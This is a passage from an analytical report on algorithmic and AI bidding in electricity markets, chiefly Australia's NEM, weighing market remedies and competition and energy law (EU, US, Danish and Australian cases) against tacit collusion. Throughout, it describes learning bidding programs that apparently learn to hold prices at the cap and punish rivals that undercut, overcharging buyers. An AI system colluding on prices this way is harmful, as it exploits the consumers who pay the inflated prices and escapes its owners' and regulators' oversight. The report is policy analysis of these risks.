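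Less disclosure, limits on rebidding and rewards for price cuts would disrupt how sellers respond to each other, so they are aimed mainly at collusion. Price caps, automatic offer caps, forward contracts and new entry restrain high prices whatever the cause.

### Publishing less, or publishing later

The AEMC staff give two examples: delaying the release of past bids and prices, and publishing only the network limits that currently restrict flows. They argue that customers gain little from such data because few of them can respond to wholesale prices. They also cite Byrne and de Roos's study of petrol retailers in Perth, where detailed public prices, including the next day's price at every station, helped retailers collude tacitly.

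A delay lets a seller that undercuts keep its gains for longer. If rivals respond k auctions later, collusion is stable only if

δᵏ ≥ (D − C) / (D − P),

with the same symbols as before. For the two 100 MW stations, the right-hand side is about 0.5. If their programs have a discount factor of 0.99, a delay of six hours is enough to make undercutting profitable. For an owner who discounts profits at 10% a year, the delay would have to exceed seven years. Late publication could therefore disrupt programs that are much less patient than their owners, but not patient ones.

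Even if bids were hidden, sellers would still see the clearing price and their own sales. A station that suddenly sold nothing could work out that its only rival had undercut it. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou's simulated generators learned to punish undercutting from past prices and their own results, without seeing rivals' bids. Hiding bids would probably help more in a region with a dozen batteries and variable wind, where a lost sale has many possible causes.

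Publishing coarser data could put smaller companies at a disadvantage. If the operator published only the total energy stored in a region, a company whose software ran most of the batteries there would still know their individual charge levels, while its smaller competitors would not.

Restricting disclosure has other substantial drawbacks. Batteries seem to have bid more efficiently after the disclosure reform of July 2025, and outside researchers need the same data to look for collusion. Programs without memory may also compete harder when they can calculate what they would have earned with different bids. Giving regulators and approved researchers immediate access, and everyone else delayed access, would solve only the problem of monitoring for collusion.

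### Limits on rebidding

The NEM already restricts rebidding. According to the AEMC staff, a seller may change its bid only after learning of a change in material conditions, and must then do so as soon as practicable. The rules also prohibit false or misleading bids, but they let a seller rebid because of an expectation it genuinely holds, even one that is neither likely nor reasonable. A forecasting program can produce a new expectation every five minutes, so this restriction hardly slows it down.

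A stricter rule might allow one bid a day. Rivals would then have to wait up to 288 auctions to start a price war, which would have the same effect on the collusion condition as a one-day delay in publication. But slower responses don't always prevent collusion. In Klein's experiments, Q-learners could change prices only in turn, and they still kept them above the competitive level. Tests of how rebidding limits affect learning sellers in power auctions are hard to find.

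Such limits could also curb ordinary market power. The AER found that coal plants' commercial rebidding drove high prices between early May and early August 2024. In New South Wales, these prices exceeded the limit on the seven-day total, which triggered a temporary lower cap from 8 to 15 May.

Limits on rebidding would mainly burden batteries. Fluence (2026), which sells the Mosaic autobidder and so has an interest in the outcome, told the AER in a submission that its software may update a battery's available power every five minutes for the rest of the day. Suppose a battery holds 100 MWh and has offered 100 MW for the hour from seven o'clock. If it sells 50 MWh at five because the price has risen, and does not recharge, it can deliver only 50 MW throughout the hour from seven. Without a rebid, the system operator would be relying on 50 MW that the battery cannot supply.

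A regulator could allow rebids for physical reasons and restrict those for commercial ones. Fluence objects that many rebids have both motives, as when a commercial decision at five changes what a battery can physically do at seven. A limit on very late rebids would be narrower. AFMA, a financial-markets association, reported in *Rebidding and Technical Parameters Guideline* (2026) that some members worry that frequent late rebids by batteries could disconnect dispatch from efficient price signals. AFMA's members also include firms that broadly support autobidders.

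The Justice and Equity Centre, a consumer advocate, doubts that counting rebids is useful at all. In *Updates to the AER's Rebidding and Technical Parameters Guideline* (2026), it argues that the problem is illegitimate rebids, which regulators can't identify because they assess each bid separately. It wants regulators to have the power to examine a battery's bids together with those of the owner's other plants. That would help them detect a company that holds back its battery to earn more from coal, but it wouldn't show how two separately owned bidding programs respond to each other.

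### Rewarding the seller that cuts its price

Online marketplaces can influence competition by deciding which sellers customers see first. Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2023), in *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms*, studied rules that steer customers towards sellers that cut their prices. In theory, such rules can benefit customers greatly even if sellers are infinitely patient and want to collude. In simulations with Q-learners, the benefits could depend on a more elaborate rule that accounts for past behaviour. Under that rule, a seller that wins a prominent position by cutting its price keeps an advantage in the next round unless it raises the price again.

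A power auction already favours the cheapest seller, so the simple rule would add nothing. An equivalent of the more elaborate rule would give a seller that undercuts its rival priority in later auctions. Suppose the two 100 MW stations, each with a cost of $20, share the market at the $100 cap and earn $4,000 an hour each. Station X cuts its offer slightly, sells 100 MWh and earns almost $8,000. It also gains priority, so its rival must now offer more than $40 below X's price to take the sale.

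The rival can't profitably offer below 60, so X can offer 60, keep the whole market and still earn 4,000 an hour during the price war, as much as it earned from colluding. Undercutting is therefore profitable however patient X is. With a cost advantage of only $10, X would earn 1,000 an hour during the war, and the threshold discount factor would rise only from 0.50 to 0.57.

With this protection, X may be able to keep the price at 60 once it has priority, whereas competition without the rule would bring it down to 20. The operator might also have to pass over a cheaper plant, which conflicts with the purpose of the auction. Johnson and colleagues' evidence comes from theory and simulated shops, so applying the idea to power auctions is speculative.

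### Price caps

A price cap limits the harm from any high price. In Kell and colleagues' simulation of the British market, a cap at about twice the average price removed most of the effect of a single learning company's market power. The AEMC staff also expect caps to make collusion harder to sustain, because they reduce its returns. That does not hold for the two identical stations, where a lower cap reduces the gain from undercutting in the same proportion as the profit from colluding, so the threshold remains 0.50.

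A cap does have the effect the staff describe if the stations' costs differ. Suppose one station's cost is 20 and the other's is 40, and they split sales equally.

| Price cap ($/MWh) | Lowest discount factor that keeps the cheaper station colluding |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.67 |
| 80 | 0.75 |
| 60 | 1.00 |

In a price war, the cheaper station can earn 2,000 an hour by offering just below 40. With a cap of 60, it earns no more than that by colluding, so any immediate gain makes undercutting worthwhile.

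A cap can also make coordination easier by giving sellers an obvious price to aim for, called a focal point. The AEMC staff cite Knittel and Stango's 2003 study of US credit cards, in which companies' interest rates tended to move towards a legal ceiling even though competition would have kept them below it. A Q-learner treats the cap as just the last price on its list. A language model might treat it as special, as might a trader who chooses the price bands for an autobidder. NEM sellers already place some capacity near the cap to benefit from extreme events, so bids that bunch there aren't good evidence of coordination.

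The level of the cap also matters. Bidders could plausibly target a cap of a few hundred dollars every evening, but a cap of $23,200 is too far above ordinary prices to be a plausible target in most auctions.

Low caps also discourage investment in plants that run rarely. Suppose such a plant has fixed costs of $100,000 per MW a year and fuel costs of $150 per MWh. With a cap of $23,200 per MWh, it covers its fixed costs after a little over four hours of sales at the cap price, but with a cap of $300 it needs 667 hours. Australia raised its cap from $20,300 to $23,200 in July 2026, according to Ashurst's *Australian electricity and gas markets* (2026).

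### Replacing the offers of pivotal sellers

Several US markets go further and automatically replace a seller's offer when the seller faces too little competition. PJM, which runs the largest of these markets, uses the three-pivotal-supplier test when a transmission line is full. For each seller that can help supply the area behind the line, PJM adds up the available capacity, subtracts the capacity of that seller and the two largest other sellers, and divides the remainder by the amount needed. The seller fails if the result is 1 or less.

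Suppose an area needs 100 MW and six sellers have 230 MW between them.

| Seller's capacity (MW) | Capacity left (MW) | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 80 | 0.80 | Fails |
| 50 | 80 | 0.80 | Fails |
| 40 | 80 | 0.80 | Fails |
| 40 | 80 | 0.80 | Fails |
| 30 | 90 | 0.90 | Fails |
| 10 | 110 | 1.10 | Passes |

No single seller or pair of sellers is pivotal, because 170 MW remains without the largest seller and 120 MW without the two largest. But the three largest could raise the price if they acted together, so PJM can cap their offers at cost, normally plus an allowance of up to 10%, without proving that they coordinate. The test is therefore attractive as a safeguard against tacit collusion, although its purpose is to control market power in general.

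Both 100 MW stations would fail the test. With their offers capped at $22, collusion could raise the price at most $2 above cost, compared with $80 under the ordinary cap. In Seredyński and Tsaousoglou's market, the four generators would fail at every level of demand, even without line limits, because removing any three leaves no more than 42 MW. The test would therefore have covered both cases in which they found signs of tacit collusion. This is only a calculation, because experiments that apply the test to learning sellers are hard to find.

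The operator has to know each seller's cost. Some US markets can use a plant's own accepted offers over the previous 90 days as a reference, and intervene only if a new offer is well above it. A learning program could find that raising its offers gradually lets it charge more later. A reference price that is too low can also waste a battery's energy. If the operator forces a battery to sell at $110 at five o'clock when its energy will be worth $300 at seven, less will be left for the evening peak.

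The NEM has no equivalent automatic test. Such a test could matter most in the evenings and in Queensland, where the AER finds that large sellers are still often pivotal.

### Forward contracts

Forward contracts make collusion harder to sustain, as the earlier swap example illustrated, but they affect a bidding program only if its owner includes them in the profit the program maximises. A battery program trained on auction revenue alone would bid as though the contracts didn't exist.

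An expert panel led by Tim Nelson reviewed the NEM's wholesale rules for Australia's governments and recommended a permanent market-making obligation. Ashurst's *What's in the NEM Wholesale Market Settings Review Final Report* explains that large suppliers would have to offer to buy and sell contracts, with a limit on the gap between the two prices. The obligation would begin in South Australia and at first cover only cap contracts there. Energy ministers could opt out for their own regions.

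Cap contracts would mainly discourage extreme prices. Suppose a station has sold cap contracts with a limit of $300 on 40 of its 50 MWh. If collusion raises the price from $5,000 to $10,000, the station gains only on the other 10 MWh, whereas it gains on all 50 if the price rises from $60 to $90. The AEMC's own example of small, coordinated withholding is like the second case.

A market maker does not have to be a net seller of contracts, since it quotes prices for both buying and selling. The obligation might still make it easier for others to hedge, but quoting prices in a volatile market is costly and risky. Nelson's *Policy Options for Strengthening Australia's Electricity Market During the Renewable Transition* bases its case for the reform on managing risk and supporting competition, and does not mention collusion between algorithms. Ashurst notes that the coal and gas plants that traditionally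 supplied many swaps are leaving the market, so contracts could restrain sellers less in future unless other firms supply swaps in their place.

### More rivals, more lines and customers who respond

New sellers reduce market power and make tacit collusion harder, and Calvano and colleagues' simulations suggest that this is also true of learning sellers. More transmission capacity may also help, since generators in Seredyński and Tsaousoglou's simulations charged only modest markups when there were no line limits.

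The AER reports that battery capacity in the NEM has more than doubled since mid-2024 and that owners have become more diverse. It also warns that late replacements for the 15.7 gigawatts of coal and gas capacity due to close over the next decade could leave the remaining sellers with more market power. Interconnectors between regions help only while they have spare capacity. AEMC staff suggest easier grid connections and more flexible ways to share the cost of interconnectors, but lines and plants take years to build.

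Building more batteries does not necessarily add competitors to the market. According to RenewEconomy's *Regulator outlines fears of AIs and battery trading collusion*, established electricity companies own or control many of the batteries under construction. Other batteries may use the same software supplier as a rival.

Customers who use less power when prices rise limit the profit from collusion. Suppose buyers in the market with two 100 MW stations use 1 MW less for every dollar the price rises above 20. The stations' most profitable collusive price then falls from 100 to 70, and their joint profit falls from 8,000 to 2,500 an hour. The threshold discount factor doesn't change, so the main benefit is a smaller overcharge.

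Australia adopted a rule in December 2024 to let household batteries and flexible customers, grouped into virtual power plants, compete in dispatch. PV Tech's *Virtual power plants in Australia to compete with large-scale generators from 2027* gives a start date of May 2027, but the market operator has since proposed a pause. The Nelson panel wants participation to be mandatory above certain sizes, with full implementation by 2030.

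Household batteries would do less to limit collusion if a few companies controlled them. In Abada and Lambin's early simulation, a few companies did control them, and the outcome looked collusive.

### Limits on one software provider

A limit on the share of battery capacity that one provider may bid would target shared software. Eschenbaum's results suggest a possible limit of 30% of the capacity near the clearing price, because below that share the study found little sign that bids served other owners' profits.

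A 30% regional limit would require at least four providers in each region. Counting only batteries with a known provider, Fluence would have to give up more than half of the capacity it bids for in New South Wales. A simple regional limit would also fit Eschenbaum's measure poorly, because a provider with 25% of a region's batteries could still have 60% of the capacity near the clearing price in a given auction.

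The limit would force some owners to switch to software they consider worse, and might discourage suppliers close to it from improving their products. It could also favour large companies that write their own software, unless it covered them too. Trials of such a limit, in a market or in a simulation, are hard to find.

Even if it worked, a limit on shared bidding programs would not prevent tacit collusion between independent learners, because the separate programs that replaced a shared one might still learn to keep prices high. Requiring a provider to separate its customers' data and settings would be less disruptive, but a common forecast could still make those customers' bids move together.

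### What Australia has done so far

The Nelson panel took up the AEMC's concern in its draft report of August 2025. Kelly noted in *Bidding algorithms* that the panel wanted the market bodies and the competition authority to develop rule changes on rebidding and algorithmic bidding. The Clean Energy Council (2025), an industry group, saw no case yet for the competition authority to review bidding algorithms, but it wanted the AER to be better able to assess rebidding.

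The final report, in December 2025, recommended gradual reforms to address excessive and algorithmic bidding and to make batteries' stored energy more visible. Making stored energy more visible conflicts with the AEMC staff's advice on disclosure. In the implementation plan that AFMA quotes, the first step is only to "develop a broader understanding of the risks and opportunities created by algorithmic bidding", with rule changes to follow if needed. Energy ministers asked the AEMC to lead this work.

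The AER opened a consultation on its rebidding guideline on 3 March 2026 and asked for views on AI in bidding. One proposal was to label bids that came from an autobidder. Fluence replied that many firms would label all their bids, because they use automated tools to help prepare and submit them. The Justice and Equity Centre objected that a label might help investigators afterwards but would not make tacit collusion less likely. It also considered the proposed duties too vague to enforce. AFMA thought the AER should wait for the AEMC.

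The AER then postponed the new guideline because of the proposed pause to the reform for virtual power plants. On 5 August it published interim guidance, *Automated bidding and utilisation of third-party services Compliance Bulletin* (2026), which has no legal force. The AER expects owners to supervise their autobidders and regards a system as riskier if the owner can't check or adjust bids before they reach the market operator. It also expects bids made through a supplier to be independent and to reflect each owner's plant, portfolio and commercial aims.

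That expectation addresses shared software more directly than learned collusion. Two programs with different owners, suppliers and data could meet it and still learn to punish each other for undercutting. The bulletin's advice on records may be more useful. The AER suggests keeping the instructions, triggers and thresholds behind each automated rebid, and would accept system logs that capture the inputs, decision logic and outputs. Such a log could explain a bid from a program that follows written rules, but a neural network's decision logic may be only a large set of numbers, even though its inputs and outputs are easy to record.

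## Competition law and energy market law

If two separately developed programs learned to collude, would their owners have broken any law? In the earlier example, two 100 MW stations each produce power at $20 per MWh, and the price cap is $100 per MWh. Suppose each owner has built its own learning program, trained it on public data and set it to maximise profit. After some months both programs offer at the cap, and each has learned to lower its offer to cost for a while if the other undercuts it. The owners have never spoken to each other. Buyers pay $10,000 an hour for 100 MWh that cost $2,000 to produce.

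### Cartel law and parallel offers

In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. The Supreme Court wrote in *Brooke Group* (1993) that tacit collusion is "not in itself unlawful", and held in *Twombly* (2007) that a plaintiff who alleges only parallel conduct can't take the case to the evidence stage. Courts therefore look for extra facts, such as secret meetings or conduct that would make no sense for a firm acting alone. The two stations' conduct seems to fit the second description, since either could nearly double its profit in the next hour by slightly undercutting the other. But a firm that expects its rival to retaliate has its own reason not to undercut, so a judge would probably dismiss the case.

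The European Union's cartel rule, Article 101 of its main treaty, covers agreements and also "concerted practices", which are looser. In *Dyestuffs* (1972), the Court of Justice described a concerted practice as firms knowingly substituting practical cooperation for the risks of competition. The Court has also held that firms may adapt intelligently to their competitors' actual or likely conduct, as long as they have no direct or indirect contact about it. In *Wood Pulp* (1993), it accepted parallel prices as proof of concertation only where concertation is the sole plausible explanation. Two programs that learn from the clearing price are adapting intelligently in this sense. The result might change if the programs sent each other messages through offers that never sell, but an authority would have to show that these offers were contact rather than experimentation.

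*Algorithmic Collusion and Australian Competition Law* (Chan, 2021) examines the Australian rules with the NEM in mind. The ban on cartels covers contracts, arrangements and understandings, and the courts require a meeting of minds in which at least one party commits itself to a course of action. They apply this requirement strictly. An appeal court found no understanding in a case involving the petrol retailer Apco because Apco had not committed to the price rises, even though its employee took part in the phone calls that arranged them and knew what the calls were for.

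Australian judges sometimes infer an understanding from parallel conduct. One did so when shops selling Sheridan sheets, whose representatives had met, offered no other explanation for their prices. In a later case about detergent makers, the judge refused to infer one because the firms' conduct had innocent explanations. Chan points out that a bidding program always has an innocent explanation because it has many legitimate uses.

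Australia also has a newer ban on concerted practices. No court had interpreted it when Chan wrote, but Chan expected it to still require communication. The ban on misusing market power seems no more likely to apply, because it concerns conduct by a single firm that lessens competition, and courts had not treated a firm raising its own price as a breach. Some regulators had suggested using it anyway. In 2017, the head of Australia's competition authority answered "let's wait and see" when asked about robots that collude by themselves.

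So the two owners would probably escape cartel law in all three places, since their independent learners are not carrying out a human agreement. If there had been an agreement, the owners couldn't have blamed the software. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors treat a pricing algorithm much like an employee under the firm's control, and Chan notes that Australian courts don't regard algorithms as agents in their own right. In the American *Topkins* case, sellers on Amazon agreed on prices and then wrote programs to carry out the agreement. The use of programs was no obstacle for the court, and Topkins received three years' probation and a fine of about $20,000.

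An owner could test ten bidding programs and choose one because it tends to settle on high prices with its rivals. This still isn't an agreement, as long as the rivals chose their own programs separately.

### A common agent in Denmark

A competition authority has more to build a case on when competitors use the same agent, because each has a contract with that agent. The clearest example from a power auction did not involve learning software. Energinet, the state-owned operator of the Danish grid, buys reserve capacity that can start within 15 minutes. It usually bought 282 MW for western Denmark in a daily uniform-price auction, according to *Effekthandel ApS mod Konkurrencerådet* (Sø- og Handelsretten, 2025), a judgment of Denmark's Maritime and Commercial High Court that quotes the competition authority's decision at length. Energinet told bidders the price and the total it had bought,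 but not each other's bids.

From September 2019 a new company, Effekthandel, set the prices for 46 heat-and-power plants and three regulating plants, which exist mainly to provide reserves. It took a commission and divided the auction revenue among the plants by registered capacity, whether or not their bids had won. Monthly emails to the plants covered the payments, the registered capacity and the purpose of the pool.

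Sharing revenue removes most of the temptation to underbid, which is what makes tacit collusion hard to sustain. If all 49 plants had equal shares, a plant whose lower bid brought in another 10,000 kroner would keep about 204 of them, so it would take no threat of a price war to deter it.

On two days Energinet received 44 identical price bids from 44 different plants. It complained in January 2021, and investigators carried out an inspection that May. In October 2023 the Danish Competition Council decided that Effekthandel and the 49 plants had made an illegal agreement, which had lasted until at least August 2022. The plants had not discussed bids with one another, but the Danish Competition and Consumer Authority's *The Danish Competition Council* (2023) explains that the agreement was still illegal because each plant had handed its pricing to the same company, and the evidence showed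 that they had done so to raise prices.

Pooling in itself was ordinary, because the smallest permitted bid was 5 MW and small plants had to combine to reach it. In the decision's example, three producers offer 1 MW at 4 kroner, 1 MW at 3.50 and 3 MW at 3.75, and an intermediary combines these into a single 5 MW bid at the weighted average of 3.75. Each of these producers still chooses its own price, whereas Effekthandel's customers had given up that choice.

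Effekthandel and eight of the plants went to the Competition Appeals Tribunal, which upheld the decision against them in 2024, as the Danish Competition and Consumer Authority (2024) announced. The remaining cases went straight to court. On 25 November 2025 the court ruled on six test cases and found that Effekthandel and the plants had coordinated bids unlawfully and that reserve prices had risen as a result. The fines, which the Danish Competition and Consumer Authority's *Maritime and Commercial High Court* (2025) lists, were small:

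| Firm fined | Months of infringement | Fine (kroner) |
|---|---|---|
| Effekthandel | 44 | 29,000 |
| Jetsmark Energiværk | 36 | 300,000 |
| Bramming Fjernvarme | 4 | 200,000 |
| Hvide Sande Fjernvarme | 2 | 100,000 |
| Brønderslev Varme and Ø Brønderslev, jointly | 21 | 45,000 |
| Brøns Kraftvarmeværk | 40 | 40,000 |

The court first set Effekthandel's fine at 1,075,000 kroner, but the law limits a fine to 10% of a company's yearly turnover. The plants had believed the scheme was legal, partly on the advice of Effekthandel's lawyer. That mistake reduced their fines but did not excuse them.

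The plants accepted the judgment, and their lawyer put the reduction in their fines at 98.5%, according to Danish Offshore Industry's *Heating plants drop appeal in cartel case* (2026). Only Effekthandel appealed to the Western High Court. At least one of the other plants, Karup Varmeværk, has since settled. It admitted taking part until May 2023 and agreed to pay 150,000 kroner, according to a court record published in June by Konkurrence- og Forbrugerstyrelsen (2026), the same authority under its Danish name. The fines in the test cases total 714,000 kroner, but compensation to the buyer, Energinet, may be larger. In October 2026 Energinet demanded compensation for a loss that it provisionally puts at about 150 million kroner, plus interest, according to B.T.'s *Energinet kræver erstatning efter kraftvarmeværkers priskoordinering* (2026).

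Only part of this carries over to batteries that share an autobidder. The Danish plants knew that others had signed the same contract, and they shared the proceeds. A battery owner typically keeps its own revenue and may not know which software its rivals use. Such knowledge matters in EU law. In *Eturas* (2016), an online booking system sent travel agencies a message about a cap on discounts. The Court of Justice held that agencies that knew of the message could be presumed to have colluded unless they distanced themselves from it, but that sending the message did not prove they knew of it. Australian courts might reach a similar result. Chan describes a rugby league case in which judges inferred an understanding between clubs that had signed nearly identical contracts with league officials, because each club knew about the others' contracts.

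### RealPage and California's new law

The main American dispute over shared pricing software concerns apartments. The Justice Department and several states sued RealPage in 2024, alleging that its software used landlords' confidential data to align their rents. In November 2025 the two sides announced a settlement, which Rico (2025), in *Deal emerges from antitrust lawsuit that alleged landlords used pricing software*, reported. RealPage agreed to several limits:

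- It may not use competitors' confidential data when it calculates a rent, or data on active leases when it trains its models.
- It has to stop surveying landlords for such information.
- It has to remove or redesign features that hold back rent cuts or align competitors' prices, under the eye of a court-appointed monitor, as ProPublica reported.

MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026) reported the court's approval on 18 May, though its headline calls the approval final and its summary calls it preliminary. The landlords are settling one by one. The court has approved a deal with Greystar, which manages over 820,000 homes and has separately agreed to pay nine states $7 million, according to Courthouse News. A final consent judgment for another landlord, LivCor, followed no later than July, according to Mealey's *Final Judgment Entered As To LivCor In Rental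 Market Software Antitrust Dispute* (2026).

Settlements leave open whether using the same algorithm amounts to an agreement. In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit held that Las Vegas hotels did not restrain trade merely by each buying a licence for the same pricing software. However, the hotels' confidential data was not pooled, and the plaintiffs had dropped their claim of a conspiracy between the hotels. The RealPage terms wouldn't change much in a market like the NEM, where the operator publishes most of what a forecasting program needs. A supplier could respect every limit on confidential data and still give all its customers the same forecast.

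California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, defines a "common pricing algorithm" as any method that two or more persons use and that relies on competitor data to influence a price. The data doesn't have to be confidential, so the definition looks wide enough to cover a shared autobidder. Using or distributing such an algorithm is illegal if it is part of an agreement to restrain trade or involves coercing another business into adopting the recommended price. The law also makes it easier to start a case under California's antitrust statute, because plaintiffs no longer have to allege facts that tend to exclude independent action.

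None of this applies to the two stations. Each uses its own program, so there is no common algorithm, and making a case easier to start doesn't help a plaintiff who must eventually prove an agreement that doesn't exist.

### Collective dominance in the European Union

Article 102 of the EU treaty prohibits the abuse of a dominant position and doesn't require an agreement. Several firms can hold such a position together. The European Commission (2026) published guidelines on Article 102 on 3 September, and their chapter on collective dominance is the closest that any major authority has come to a legal route against independent learners. The Commission states that collective dominance can arise from tacit coordination alone, without a contract or shared ownership. It lists four things to examine:

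| Factor | The two stations |
|---|---|
| Can the firms find common terms? | Yes, the cap is an obvious price and the stations are identical |
| Can each see whether the other keeps to them? | Yes, a station that is undercut sells nothing |
| Does a credible threat deter cheating? | Yes, each program has learned to drop to cost |
| Can outsiders or customers undo the result? | No, in this market there are no other sellers |

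The Commission discusses algorithms under the first two. It writes that algorithms from platforms or third parties may help even quite different firms coordinate tacitly, and that AI may let firms observe each other in otherwise opaque markets. In a footnote, it says the growing use of algorithms may lead to more findings of collective dominance. It also concedes that authorities have rarely used Article 102 against tacit coordination. It asks for fairly little proof of deterrence. A credible deterrent has to exist, but nobody has to show that a firm ever retaliated or threatened to.

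Many learning bidders would still escape liability under the third factor, because programs that keep prices high by exploring poorly or misestimating demand contain no mechanism for deterring rivals from undercutting them.

Holding a dominant position is legal, so the authority also has to show an abuse. It doesn't need to prove intent, because the Commission treats abuse as an objective concept. But the guidelines deal with abuses that exclude competitors. The two stations overcharge customers without excluding anyone, which is a different kind of abuse, called excessive pricing. The Commission says its analysis of dominance applies to excessive pricing too, but it gives no guidance on when a price is excessive.

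Excessive pricing is hard to prove, as a Danish case shows. A group of 1,004 companies claimed 4.4 billion kroner plus interest from Ørsted, alleging that its predecessor had abused its position to push up power prices in western Denmark. After more than 18 years in the courts, the Maritime and Commercial High Court cleared Ørsted in June 2026 in the first six companies' case, finding the abuse unproven, as B.T.'s *Domstol frifinder Ørsted i sag med milliardkrav* (2026) reported. That case involved one allegedly dominant firm with human bidders, whereas a case against two firms would also have to prove that they held a dominant position collectively.

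The Commission has tried something similar once in electricity. In 2008 it took the preliminary view that E.ON was collectively dominant in Germany together with other large generators and might have withheld capacity to raise prices. E.ON offered to sell about 5,000 MW of power stations, and the Commission closed the case without finding a breach. The new guidelines cite that decision to support the point that one member of a dominant group can commit the abuse alone. A settlement that breaks up the sellers' capacity would also work against learning bidders, without anyone having to explain in court how a neural network sets its bids.

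ITIF's *Comments to the European Commission Regarding Article 102* (2024), from an American think tank, objected to the draft guidelines, arguing that collective dominance adds nothing where firms have an agreement because Article 101 already covers it. That is probably right, but the argument leaves out firms with no agreement, which Article 101 does not cover. The Commission expanded the chapter on collective dominance in the final version, particularly on tacit collusion, according to White & Case's *European Commission softens its presumption-based approach in its final guidelines*.

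### Market manipulation under REMIT

Energy regulators have rules of their own, which don't start from an agreement.

| Rule | Must the regulator prove intent? | What it mainly targets |
|---|---|---|
| EU ban on manipulation (REMIT) | No | Misleading signals and artificial prices |
| EU ban on attempted manipulation (REMIT) | Yes | Failed schemes |
| US anti-manipulation rule | Yes, or recklessness | Fraud and deceit |
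| US permission to sell at market prices | No | Each seller's own market power |

Published decisions under any of these rules that turn on a learning algorithm are hard to find.

REMIT, the EU's 2011 regulation on the integrity of wholesale energy markets, defines manipulation to include orders that give misleading signals about supply, demand or price, and orders by which one person, or several acting in collaboration, secure the price at an artificial level. Traders accused of securing an artificial price can defend themselves by showing that their reasons were legitimate and that their orders fitted accepted market practice. Legitimate reasons are hard to show for a learning program. The owner of one of the two stations could truthfully say that the program maximises profit, but that is equally true of the punishment strategy and of honest bidding.

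Whether REMIT covers the stations' conduct depends on who secures the price. If either station offered at cost, the price would fall to 20 whatever the other did. The high price requires high offers from both, so a regulator would have to argue that they were "acting in collaboration", which raises much of the same problem as cartel law. The regulator could instead call each offer a misleading signal, but an offer that the station would honour is not obviously misleading. A case under REMIT would be much easier with two 60 MW stations, because a single offer at the cap would then set the price. REMIT therefore seems better suited to unilateral market power than to tacit collusion, although the phrase "artificial level" sounds as if it covers both.

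A 2024 amendment added duties for firms that trade energy by algorithm, where software decides details such as the price, quantity or timing of orders with little or no human involvement. These firms must test and monitor their systems, keep controls that prevent erroneous orders and rule breaches, and notify their national regulator and the EU's energy agency that they trade this way. The regulator can then ask them to describe their trading strategies and the limits on them. Both stations' owners would have these duties. The regulator would then know which firms use learning software, which Australian researchers have had to piece together from company filings. But most of these duties address malfunctions, and software that has learned to collude is working well for its owner.

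The monitoring that REMIT requires can also provide evidence for a cartel case. The regulation obliges Energinet to watch its markets and report suspicious trades. In that role, it asked about the 44 identical bids and received identical replies, all from Effekthandel on the plants' behalf. The replies would have been less useful as evidence if 44 separate programs had arrived at the same bid.

### Fraud and permission to sell in the United States

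The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates most American wholesale power markets. Its 2006 anti-manipulation rule prohibits fraud and deceit in connection with electricity sales. FERC interprets fraud broadly to include schemes that impair a well-functioning market, but it must prove that someone acted intentionally or recklessly. An owner who trained a bidding program in good faith meets neither standard. An owner who studied the program's behaviour, saw that it was punishing a rival and left it running might be reckless, so the rule gives owners a reason not to monitor their programs.

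The other tool is the permission sellers need to charge market prices instead of regulated ones. FERC presumes that a seller has market power if it holds 20% or more of the market in any season or is pivotal at peak demand, and the seller must then rebut this or accept limits. FERC does not have to show intent. In the large auctions, it mostly lets sellers skip these calculations because the operator already monitors offers and can replace them. The two stations, with half the market each, would fail the share test, but five learners with 19% each would pass it despite holding 95% together. FERC applies the test to each seller separately, so the test would miss the markets where coordination adds most to what single sellers can do.

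American energy law and antitrust law can treat the same bids differently. In 2006 KeySpan, a large seller of generating capacity in New York City, signed a swap with Morgan Stanley that paid KeySpan more when the auction price rose. Morgan Stanley offset the swap with an opposite contract with KeySpan's largest rival, so KeySpan in effect had a stake in that rival's sales. KeySpan kept bidding at its cap. FERC's staff concluded in 2008 that this was not manipulation, since KeySpan was free to bid up to the cap. The Justice Department challenged the swap as an agreement that restrained competition, and KeySpan paid $12 million to settle. Consumers who sued for damages lost, because an appeal court held in 2012 that FERC had authorised the auction's prices.

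Without the swap, the Justice Department would have had no agreement to challenge. Two learning programs could produce the same high bids without such a contract, and FERC's reason for clearing KeySpan would still apply.

### Banning some algorithms

In 2018 the economist Joseph Harrington proposed making certain pricing algorithms illegal in themselves, whatever their owners' intentions or contacts with competitors. Harrington argued that the law pursues communication because a manager's strategy can't be observed directly, whereas a program's strategy can be tested. Researchers would let programs learn in simulated markets, compare those that ended up colluding with those that ended up competing, and look for properties found only in the first group. Lawmakers could then ban those properties, after checking that the ban would not make pricing much less efficient.

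This fits the problem better than anything in current law, and the two stations' programs are the kind Harrington has in mind. But retaliation and competition can look the same. Suppose one station cuts its offer from 100 to 60. The other program's most profitable immediate reply is 59, which earns $3,900. If it offers 30 instead, it earns only $1,000, and a tester might conclude that it is punishing its rival. But if the program forecasts that the rival will offer 31 next, then 30 is its best offer. The tester would have to judge the program's forecast as well as its reply, and for a battery also its estimate of what stored energy will be worth. A cruder ban on any use of rivals' past prices would be easy to test, but Courthoud's simulations suggest that it might not lower prices.

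### Registration and a wider test for the NEM

Chan rejects a general ban on bidding algorithms because they also benefit the market. Chan instead proposes three measures for the NEM: publishing less about individual bids, a duty to notify, and a new legal definition. The first has the drawbacks already described.

Under the notification duty, owners would tell a regulator about the algorithms they use, much as Australian firms can already notify it of resale price maintenance, in which a supplier controls the price its resellers charge. This would cost little and give investigators a place to start, but a notification can't describe a strategy that the program hasn't learned yet. On the first day, the owner of each station could have filed a complete and honest description of a profit-maximising learner that used public data and had no instruction to coordinate. Nothing in that description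 would have pointed to the price of 100. To be of much use, a notification would have to include regular tests of what the program does in given situations, which would make it closer to an audit.

The new definition would close the gap directly by extending "concerted practice" to tacit collusion, including collusion that programs learn by themselves. Chan builds on European cases and on the legal scholar Louis Kaplow, who argued in 2013 that the law should focus on whether firms have coordinated their prices, not on how they did it. Chan thinks this would probably need legislation, since courts are unlikely to read the existing wording that broadly.

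In 1962 the antitrust scholar Donald Turner objected to this idea by asking what a court could order such firms to do. A seller ordered to stop attending meetings can comply, but it can't stop knowing that its rival will respond, and an order to bid as though it didn't know would turn the judge into a price regulator. The objection is somewhat weaker for software. A court couldn't make a manager disregard later punishment, but it could order an owner to retrain its program with a discount factor of zero, which would have that effect. This might not lower prices, since bids did not generally fall when Seredyński and Tsaousoglou retrained their generators in a similar way.
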